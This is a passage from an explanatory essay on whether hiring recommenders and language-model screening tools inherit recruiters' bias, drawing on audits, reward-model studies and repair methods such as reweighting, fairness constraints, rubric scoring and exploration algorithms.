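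A ratio below 1 is also weak evidence of bias by itself, because it compares all the women in the database with all the men, whatever their occupation. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women work in the trades, and everyone else works in care. If 70 of every 100 contacts are for jobs in the trades, and recruiters choose at random among people in the right occupation, they will contact 38 women for every 62 men, a ratio of 0.61. Occupation does not explain everything, though. Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within job categories for the people recruiters contacted, and found 0.59 for electricians, 0.73 for childcare and 1.39 for executive management.

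The most hopeful result is that recruiters who consulted the recommender contacted the most balanced set of candidates. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". But recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the jobs where they looked may already have differed from the jobs where they didn't.

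The recommender's own lists suggest that they did. It made a list for every job, whether or not the recruiter looked at it. The ratio for its top candidates was 0.71 in jobs where recruiters looked and 0.70 overall, which implies about 0.68 in jobs where they did not. For the full lists of 100, the ratio was 0.66 where recruiters looked and 0.64 overall, which implies about 0.61 where they did not. So the lists were more balanced, by 0.03 to 0.05, in the jobs where recruiters went on to look, even before any recruiter had touched them. The difference between the two groups of recruiters was 0.04, so the mix of jobs could explain all of it.

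The later searches are somewhat harder to explain this way, because their ratio of 0.88 is 0.06 higher than the ratio for recruiters who skipped the recommendations. Recruiters may have tried to make up for a list with few women, but the search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters would have had to guess gender from the rest of the CV. Jobindex could find out whether the recommendations help by hiding them for a random half of its jobs.

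## Do language models used for screening inherit recruiters' discrimination?

An employer can paste a CV and a job description into a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and ask whether to interview the applicant. Most of such a model's training does not involve recruiters' decisions, so the inheritance result cannot be used to predict whether it will share recruiters' prejudice. The result does apply if an employer or vendor further trains the model on past selections.

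### What a language model learns to predict

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, where the label is the word the writer used. If writers follow "the nurse said that" with "she" more often than "he", the model learns those frequencies, which are averages over writers, not recruiters. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model to predict the words of example answers they have chosen.

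Preference training uses a decision label. People called annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that get a high reward. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, give the standard loss for training a reward model:

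−log σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. The average loss is smallest when that probability equals the share of annotators who chose the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer "interview her" to "reject her". The best difference in reward is then log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the annotators were more prejudiced against women and only 40 chose "interview her", the difference would be −0.41.

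The reasoning behind Theorem 2 therefore also applies to reward models, but these inherit the annotators' prejudice, and only if it affects the annotators' choices. For example, an annotator's choice between two cake recipes doesn't show whom they would hire.

| Training stage | Label | Whose prejudice it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next word in a text | The writers' |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Next word in an example answer | The answer writers' |
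| Preference training | Which answer a person chose | The annotators' |
| Tuning on an employer's records | Whom the recruiter selected | The recruiters' |

### Annotators and reward models

A direct test would vary the annotators' prejudice and train a model on each set of choices. *BA-DPO* (2026) does part of this. It simulates 60 annotators with known biases, has four of them judge each pair of answers, and trains language models on their judgments. The simulated biases concern gender-coded and race-coded text, so the study tracks how a text marker, rather than human prejudice, spreads through training.

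Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on people's real choices, including some from Reddit, where upvotes show which of two replies readers preferred. They then put "I am a woman." before one copy of an answer and "I am a man." before another, and checked which copy the model preferred. A model trained on a legal advice forum preferred the woman's copy 90% of the time. It preferred a copy beginning "I am black." to one beginning "I am white." 79% of the time.

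Before training on preference data, the language models had different biases. One preferred "white" to "hispanic", for example, and another the reverse. Models trained on the Reddit data consistently preferred "woman" and "black". Those trained on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which the answers are machine-written, tended to prefer "white" to "black". The direction of the bias therefore seems to come mainly from the preference data.

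This does not show that the voters were prejudiced, which Kumar and colleagues did not measure. The legal advice model also preferred "I am a man." to no introduction 93% of the time, so it may mostly have learned to reward a personal opening. The added sentences describe the person answering, not a job applicant.

Other studies also find bias in reward models but don't establish where it came from. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that little is known about who annotates most of the datasets, which makes it hard to trace a bias back to the annotators. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that preference training can magnify slight skews in the data, but the skews it examines are in style, such as length and jargon.

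### The hiring audits

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them matched applications with different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models, using about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The two applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for each applicant.

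GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, and treated both the same in the other 94% of pairs. A field experiment with 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no detectable gap. Of the 13 models released after 2023, nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

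The OpenAI trend is based on one model per year. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the audit, so we cannot tell whether its bias was typical of 2023 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

Two other teams compared pretrained models with their finished versions. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models choose between pairs of applicants for 177 occupations. The finished models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others. In earlier experiments, employers had given Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer, and women 4% more.

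In ten matched pairs of models, the training after pretraining made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large and the disability penalty about 2.5 times as large. These multiples are large partly because the pretrained models barely responded to anything in the CVs. The same training made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to those weights, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew by roughly 10–50%, and the disability penalty shrank.

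In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found much smaller shifts in ten other pairs. Later training raised callbacks for Black and female applicants by only 1.1–1.5%, and the racial shift almost disappeared when they left out two unusual models. The difference may be partly because Bone and colleagues signalled race and gender through names, whereas Wang, Shen and Thaler stated them outright in each CV. Training against discrimination may have more effect when the CV states race or gender outright.

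Bone and colleagues did find that later training consistently changed how models treated age. It made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift went against older applicants in eight of the ten pairs. In the Olmo models, whose intermediate versions are public, the age bias arose during supervised fine-tuning, so annotators' choices between answers can't explain it.

The finished models also agreed with one another more. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models tended to reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the finished models, the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Most of the overall rise probably comes from agreement about qualifications, since each applicant competed against one other and ten perfect judges would unanimously reject half of all applicants. The gap between age groups is more worrying, because a bias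 that most models share would hurt the same applicants at one employer after another.

Most of the evidence on gender shows language models favouring women. In Gao and colleagues' audit, ten of the 13 models with gender results favoured women, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Overall, these were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most of them recommended lower pay for women.

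The wording of the job posting also affects bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates. Postings with assertive words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, and postings that asked for "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may also depend on how the task is framed. An audit that uses only one prompt could easily miss a bias that appears with another.

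None of these audits contradicts bias inheritance. Employers mostly keep applicants' files and hiring decisions private, so a general-purpose model was probably trained on few of them. If one company's recruiters became more prejudiced, the text and annotators' choices used to train GPT-5.4-mini would hardly change, so its scores would hardly change either. The model may still learn stereotypes from what people write, but later training can weaken or reverse them.

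### Tuning on an employer's own records

An audit of a general-purpose model provides little evidence of how the same model will behave after an employer has trained it on past selections. Employers have a reason for this training, because specialised models can be more accurate. *ConFit v3* (2026), a system trained to match CVs to jobs, outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on two real-world datasets.

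In the earlier hiring example, a recruiter with τ = 0.1 hired 75% of the advantaged group's applicants with a certain record and 50% of the disadvantaged group's. Suppose a general-purpose model gives all of them a score of 0.6, and that training treats this starting score as if it came from 100 past cases in each group. The employer then adds real cases:

| Real cases per group | Advantaged group's score | Disadvantaged group's score | Gap |
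|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.675 | 0.550 | 0.125 |
| 900 | 0.735 | 0.510 | 0.225 |

With enough data, the gap approaches the recruiter's own 0.25, whatever the model's initial scores. Kumar and colleagues similarly saw models with different leanings converge after training on the same choices.

No published experiment seems to have tuned a language model on real recruiters' decisions and measured how much of their prejudice it learns. The closest tests use the synthetic CVs described earlier, for which researchers had lowered the women's scores. When trained on fair scores, Peña and colleagues' BERT-based tool shortlisted 77% of the best men and 80% of the best women. When trained on the biased scores, it shortlisted 88% of those men and 55% of those women.

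Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found the same pattern with nine language models. Of the applicants who belonged in the top 100, the tools trained on biased scores found 90–98% of the men but only 35–47% of the women. Removing names, pronouns and titles changed these figures to 78–86% for men and 61–71% for women. Neither team retrained the language model itself, and doing so could give different results.

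A vendor's study seems to be evidence against such inheritance. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) took a model that their employer, Eightfold, had trained on hiring data, and tested it on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The model selected the least-selected racial group at 0.957 times the rate of the most-selected group. For nine general-purpose models, the ratio was 0.809 or lower.

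The comparison is weak evidence that training on human decisions is safe. Eightfold says it built safeguards against bias into its model, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the training data. If the employers had selected racial groups at similar rates, a model that copied them would do so too. Eightfold's model was also more accurate, but this means only that it agreed with the employers more often, because the test counted a candidate as successful if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job.

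The low ratios for the general-purpose models are also not clear evidence of prejudice, because the models never saw the candidates' names and the candidates had different qualifications. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 is for Native American candidates relative to Asian candidates. The model selected Black candidates at 0.96 times the rate of white candidates.

Some systems in use learn from recruiters' behaviour. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a LinkedIn system that includes a fine-tuned language model. For one product, the system treats a recruiter's email, message or phone call to an applicant as a positive training example, so it could inherit recruiters' bias in the same way as LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters.

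Other specialised models learn from a language model instead. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a CV-matching system trained on labels from GPT-5.2 mini, so any bias it inherits from its labels would come from that model. The system matched 888 of the 927 judgements recruiters recorded, but they had seen its answer first and could just confirm it. Some may have followed the system against their own judgement, as in the experiments on biased recommendations, so a new model trained on these records might mostly copy the old one.

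## How can inherited bias be detected and repaired?

Developers normally test a model on past cases held out of the training data. If the label is a recruiter's decision, this test measures how well the model predicts the recruiter, so a model that exactly reproduces a prejudiced recruiter's decisions gets a perfect score. Cowgill makes a similar point about the compound label (Proposition 2). If a prejudiced recruiter never makes exceptions, the model fits the data well, and neither held-out cases nor more data from that recruiter would reveal a problem.

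How well a model fits the data cannot alone show whether it has inherited prejudice. A poor fit can be a good sign, because the noise that lets a model correct prejudice also makes the data harder to fit (Proposition 8), but a model can also fit badly for many other reasons.

### Paired applications

An auditor can test any screening model with matched applications, as in the hiring audits of language models. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, define a model's bias as the average gap between its scores for male and female versions of the same application. They also work out how this gap depends on prejudice in the labels. Suppose the people who scored past applications gave every man b extra points on average and took b points from every woman, whatever else was in the application. Then

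gap = baseline gap + 2b × D.

The baseline gap is the gap the test would find in the same kind of model trained on unprejudiced scores. D measures how much the swap changes the probability that the applicant is a man, given the model's inputs.

Islev and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth and added artificial prejudice to them. The model's inputs were mainly text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. Swapping names, pronouns and similar signals changed the probability by 91 percentage points, so b = 1 adds about 1.8 points to the gap.

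A model trained on the original scores favoured the female versions, with a baseline gap of −0.67. Islev and colleagues doubt that the officers favoured women, because a model with more detailed information showed almost no gap. They suggest that the embeddings did not capture something that the officers valued and that was more common among women, so the model used gender as a stand-in for it. They argue that the same mechanism could explain why Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's".

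A paired test can therefore find a gap when no human was prejudiced, and it can also miss real prejudice. By the formula, b = 0.37 would cancel the baseline gap, so the model would pass the test even though its training scores were unfair to women.

The test also detects only whether a model uses the signals that the tester changes. In the earlier example of a judge who subtracts 5 points from women, a blind model with a strong proxy still scored women 3.2 points lower. Swapping names would not reveal this gap, because the model doesn't use names and the proxy stays the same. When Islev and colleagues rewrote the applications in gender-neutral terms, a model given one man's application and one woman's still identified which was which 81% of the time.

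### Success at the margin

When outcomes are available, an auditor can use them to test whether the people who supplied the labels discriminated. If a recruiter sets a higher bar for one group, the weakest people hired from that group should do better than the weakest hired from other groups. In the hiring example with τ = 0.1, the weakest hires from the disadvantaged group have a 70% chance of doing well, compared with 60% for the weakest from other groups.

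Average success rates are a poor substitute, because they also depend on how many people are far above the bar. The difficulty is finding the people who are close to it. Random assignment of cases to strict and lenient decision-makers offers a solution, since the people whom only a lenient screener would select are the marginal ones. Suppose a strict and a lenient screener each see 100 random applicants from each group:

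| Group | Strict screener | Lenient screener | Extra people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 8 of 10 succeed | 9 of 15 succeed | 1 of 5 succeeds (20%) |
| Disadvantaged | 5 of 10 succeed | 7 of 15 succeed | 2 of 5 succeed (40%) |

Among applicants who were only just selected, those from the disadvantaged group succeed twice as often as those from the advantaged group, which suggests that the screeners hold the disadvantaged group to a higher standard. The overall success rates give the opposite impression, that the screeners are too generous to the disadvantaged group, since 68% of the advantaged group's selected applicants succeed, compared with 48% of the disadvantaged group's.

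This calculation assumes that the assignment is random and that the lenient screener would select everyone the strict one would. If the two screeners value different things, each may select people the other would reject, and the subtraction can't separate these two groups. The test also requires outcomes to be recorded fairly, and it can't distinguish dislike of a group from a mistaken belief about it. It needs a lot of data because it relies on differences between small numbers.

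### Reweighting past decisions

If a developer has only decision labels, one repair is to give some past decisions more weight than others. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) train a model and check whether it selects the disadvantaged group less often. If it does, they give more weight to that group's past selections and less to its past rejections, then retrain. They repeat this until the selection rates match.

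In the hiring example, an unprejudiced recruiter hires 75 of 100 applicants with a strong record and 50 of 100 with a weaker one. A recruiter with τ = 0.1 hires only 50 of 100 and 25 of 100, respectively, from the disadvantaged group. If each of those hires counts three times as much as a rejection, the scores become 150/(150 + 50) = 0.75 for the strong record and 75/(75 + 75) = 0.50 for the weaker one. These are the scores an unprejudiced recruiter's data would produce.

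The repair works here because prejudice happened to divide the odds of being hired by three for both records. Jiang and Nachum assume prejudice always has this form. They reason that a biased labeller still tries to be accurate, so the labels are as close to the truth as the overall amount of bias allows. Under their measure of closeness, this means prejudice multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone in the group.

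At τ = 0.2, the assumption fails. The recruiter hires 25 people with the strong record and nobody with the weaker one. A weight of nine would repair the strong record's score, but no weight can raise the score of a record with no hires. If the algorithm kept raising the weight to match the overall rates, the strong record's score would approach 1. Even then, if both records are equally common, the group's average score could not exceed 0.50, compared with 0.625 for the advantaged group.

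The developer also has to know what fair decisions would look like. Matching selection rates is correct only if an unprejudiced recruiter would have selected both groups equally often. Jiang and Nachum tested their method on images of handwritten digits, whose true labels are known. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2" and specified that 10% of the algorithm's predictions should be 2s. The corrected model was 96% accurate, compared with 88% for an uncorrected model and 98% for one trained on the true labels. Employers rarely know the equivalent figure for fair hiring decisions. The method also narrowed the gaps between groups on five standard fairness datasets, but the true labels there are unknown, so we cannot tell whether the models' predictions became more accurate.

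### Fairness constraints

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume a different kind of prejudice, in which the labeller marks each good member of the disadvantaged group as bad with the same probability, however strong the application. They prove that a model can then recover the best rule if the developer requires equal opportunity, which means selecting the same share of positively labelled people in each group.

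Suppose each group has 100 applicants with a strong record, of whom 80 are good, and 100 with a weak record, of whom 20 are good. The best rule is to select everyone with a strong record. The labeller marks half of the disadvantaged group's good applicants as bad, so only 40 of its 100 applicants with strong records and 10 of its 100 with weak records are labelled good. A model that picks the more common label for each type of record in this group would reject all of its applicants.

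Selecting the strong records meets the equal opportunity standard because it selects 80% of positively labelled people in each group: 80 of 100 in the advantaged group and 40 of 50 in the disadvantaged group. Rejecting the whole disadvantaged group would meet the standard only if the model rejected the whole advantaged group too. Rejecting everyone would disagree with 150 labels, while selecting the strong records disagrees with 110, so the model learns the right rule. The stricter equalized odds standard would not allow this rule, because it selects 20% of negatively labelled people in the advantaged group (20 of 100) but 40% in the disadvantaged group (60 of 150).

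The proof also requires the two groups to have equal shares of good applicants and the best rule to be equally accurate for both. More seriously, a recruiter with a higher bar does not reject good applicants at random. Those rejected are mostly just above the normal bar, like the missing borrowers who made the equal opportunity check misleading in Kallus and Zhou's loan example. Blum and Stangl's guarantee therefore does not cover the kind of prejudice in the decision rule c + τR.

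*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reaches a different conclusion, based on a simulation of loans with mismeasured labels. The only two repairs that worked were removing the group variable and adjusting the finished model to approve both groups at the same rate. Blum and Stangl consider equal selection rates inadequate, but their counterexample is about people missing from the data. In the example above, where the labels are wrong but nobody is missing, the right rule selects half of each group, so it also satisfies equal selection rates.

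The best constraint therefore depends on how prejudice got into the data, which may not be clear from the data itself. Blum and Stangl describe a case in which two distortions cancel out in the rate of positive labels. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 100 good and 300 bad applicants. The labeller marks half of the good ones as bad, and two-thirds of the bad ones are missing from the data. The data then contain 50 positive labels among 200 people, which matches the true rate of one in four. If the other group's rate is also one in four, a developer who reweights the data to equalize the two rates would find nothing to correct.

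### Learning where experts agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, train models on human decisions only where the experts seem to agree, and on outcomes elsewhere. They studied a child maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Models in use predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. That outcome misses at-risk children whom other kinds of help could protect.

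Only one worker assesses each call, so the data don't show directly whether workers would agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the workers' decisions and select cases where the predicted probability of a decision is very high, for example at least 95%. They then estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions had more weight. If a single worker has a large influence, the prediction may reflect that person's habits, so they leave the case out. For the remaining cases, they use the worker's decision as the label instead of the outcome. A model trained with these labels was more precise at finding high-risk cases that the original outcome did not capture.

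The method also covers cases that have no outcome data. If every worker screens out a certain kind of call, no outcomes exist for it, and the experts' agreement is the only information available.

The method offers some protection against a few prejudiced individuals but none against a shared prejudice. In the policing example, officers with τ = 0.1 search half of the Black pedestrians with record x. These decisions look inconsistent, so the method would use outcomes instead. If every officer has τ = 0.3, they search all of these pedestrians, and the method would treat the prejudice as expert consensus. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias can produce agreement and that one cannot tell from the data alone whether it has. They suggest checking whether the decisions affect different groups equally, but do not consider this check conclusive.

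### Scoring applications against a rubric

Islev and colleagues propose keeping the labels unchanged and restricting the model's inputs. With admissions staff, they listed 396 criteria, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and how strongly a referee endorsed the applicant. Language models scored each application on these criteria, and a simple model learned to use these scores to predict the admissions officers' scores.

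When Islev and colleagues added strong prejudice against women to the labels (b = 2.5), the model using text embeddings put almost no women in its top 20%. The rubric model selected a roughly stable share of women, and its selected applicants had the highest true scores of any method tested. It fitted the prejudiced labels worse than the models with embeddings did, but its predictions were closer to the original scores.

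Another repair averaged each applicant's score over male and female versions of the application. This removed the gap between paired applications, but it admitted fewer women and a weaker class than the rubric did. The embedding model had been using gender as a proxy for merit that its other inputs did not capture, and averaging removed the resulting increase in women's scores.

The test favoured the rubric in two ways. The "true" scores came from officers who presumably judged applicants by much the same criteria, and the added prejudice was unrelated to anything in the application except gender. Real prejudice may be related to the criteria. Islev and colleagues point out that if women do more public service and the labellers underrate women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. A rubric also takes a lot of expert time to build, and the language models that apply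 it may have biases of their own.

### Correcting outcomes for selection

Training on outcomes keeps the recruiter's decisions out of the label, but the developer then has to account for the people who were never selected. The simplest correction assumes that selected people resemble unselected people with the same record. Suppose recruiters interview 50 of 100 applicants who have a referral, and 20 of those 50 succeed (40%). They interview 10 of 100 applicants without one, and 5 succeed (50%). Under that assumption, an algorithm that would interview 10 applicants with referrals and 50 without should have about 4 + 25 = 29 successes out of 60.

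If recruiters can see something that is missing from the data, those 10 applicants without referrals may have been the best of the 100, in which case 50% is too high an estimate for the rest. This is the same overestimate that causes bias reversal. The correction also fails for any record from which nobody was selected.

Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers can help with hidden information, as it did for the New York bail data. Suppose screeners who interview 10%, 20% and 30% of similar applicants have success rates of 50%, 45% and 40%. If this trend continued in a straight line, a screener who interviewed everyone would have a success rate of 5%. New York's judges released most defendants, so researchers did not have to extend the line far. An employer that interviews one applicant in 20 would have to guess nearly all of the line.

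### Choosing people in order to learn about them

A firm can also collect the missing outcomes by deliberately interviewing some people about whom it has little data. An exploring algorithm does this by adding a bonus to each applicant's score that grows with the model's uncertainty. Cowgill's noisy recruiters interviewed such people by accident.

A common version ranks people by the top of a 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose a familiar type of applicant has an estimated 12% chance of being hired if interviewed, with a standard error of 1 point. An unfamiliar type has an estimate of 9%, with a standard error of 5 points. The first scores about 14% and the second about 19%, so the algorithm selects the second for an interview. If many such interviews reduce the standard error to 1 point and the estimate remains 9%, the score falls to about 11%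 and the algorithm selects the familiar type again.

Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this approach in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company from 2016 to 2019. The jobs were in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters saw only the online applications and rejected 95% of them. About one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people submitted 13% of the applications but made up under 5% of the hires.

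The team compared two algorithms that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Both learned at first from interviewed applicants from 2016 and 2017, then selected whom to interview from later applicants. The "supervised learning" algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predictions, while the exploring algorithm added the bonus to its predictions before picking. Each selected as many people as the recruiters had.

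| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The supervised algorithm more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of candidates selected, even though it was never trained on recruiters' decisions. Over the whole period, these groups' share of hires was well below their 9.4% share of interviews in the table, so a model that predicts hiring will tend to score them lower. The gap between interviews and hires could reflect real differences between candidates, unfair interviewers, or both. The exploring algorithm started from the same predictions but raised the scores of candidates with unusual backgrounds. When the team hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, 14% of the candidates it selected were Black or Hispanic,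 still above the recruiters' figure.

To measure the recruiters' preferences, the team also trained a model on a decision label, so that it would mimic their choices of whom to interview. Among interviewees, those with higher scores from this mimic were no more likely to be hired. When the mimic and the supervised algorithm each picked half of the interviewees, the firm had hired 17% of those picked only by the supervised algorithm and 7% of those picked only by the mimic. The firm's records contain all of these outcomes, so this is firmer evidence than the estimates in the table. It shows that copying recruiters was a poor way to find good hires, but the main results do not include the racial mix of the mimic's picks, so they do not measure how much prejudice the mimic inherited.

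No algorithm chose anyone for an interview, so the team inferred outcomes for rejected applicants from interviewed people with similar records. This is valid only if recruiters had no useful information beyond those records. Because applicants were assigned to screeners at random, the team could check this assumption. If recruiters had been good at spotting merit that the records didn't show, the stricter screeners' picks should have been hired more often than the lenient screeners' picks. They were hired no more often, and perhaps slightly less. This supports the estimates, although the result could also arise if the stricter screeners were worse judges.

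The team also used the random assignment to study marginal applicants, whom only a lenient screener would have interviewed, and found much smaller gains. Of those in the top half of the supervised algorithm's scores, 8.5% were hired, compared with 5.6% in the bottom half. For the exploring algorithm, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%. The standard errors are so large that chance could explain both differences. The gains are smaller partly because half of all applicants is a much broader group than the 5% or so whom the algorithms would interview. Still, the evidence for the jump from 10% to around 30% comes mainly from the inferred outcomes.

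One other estimate looks odd. When the team gave the supervised algorithm a quota, so that its choices matched the racial mix of the applicants, the estimated hiring rate dropped from 32% to about 10%. Black and Hispanic people were 19% of those chosen under the quota, so even if the firm had hired none of them and 32% of the rest, the rate would have been 26%. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, which restricted the algorithm further, but such a large drop makes me less confident in the estimates.

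The expected benefit of exploration comes from learning, but neither algorithm visibly learned anything during the 16-month test. The algorithms could update only on people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, which slowed their learning. In a simulation where Black applicants steadily improved until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed, the exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised one. The real data show that exploration can widen the range of people a firm interviews, apparently without a large loss of quality, but the benefit from learning has so far appeared only in the simulation.
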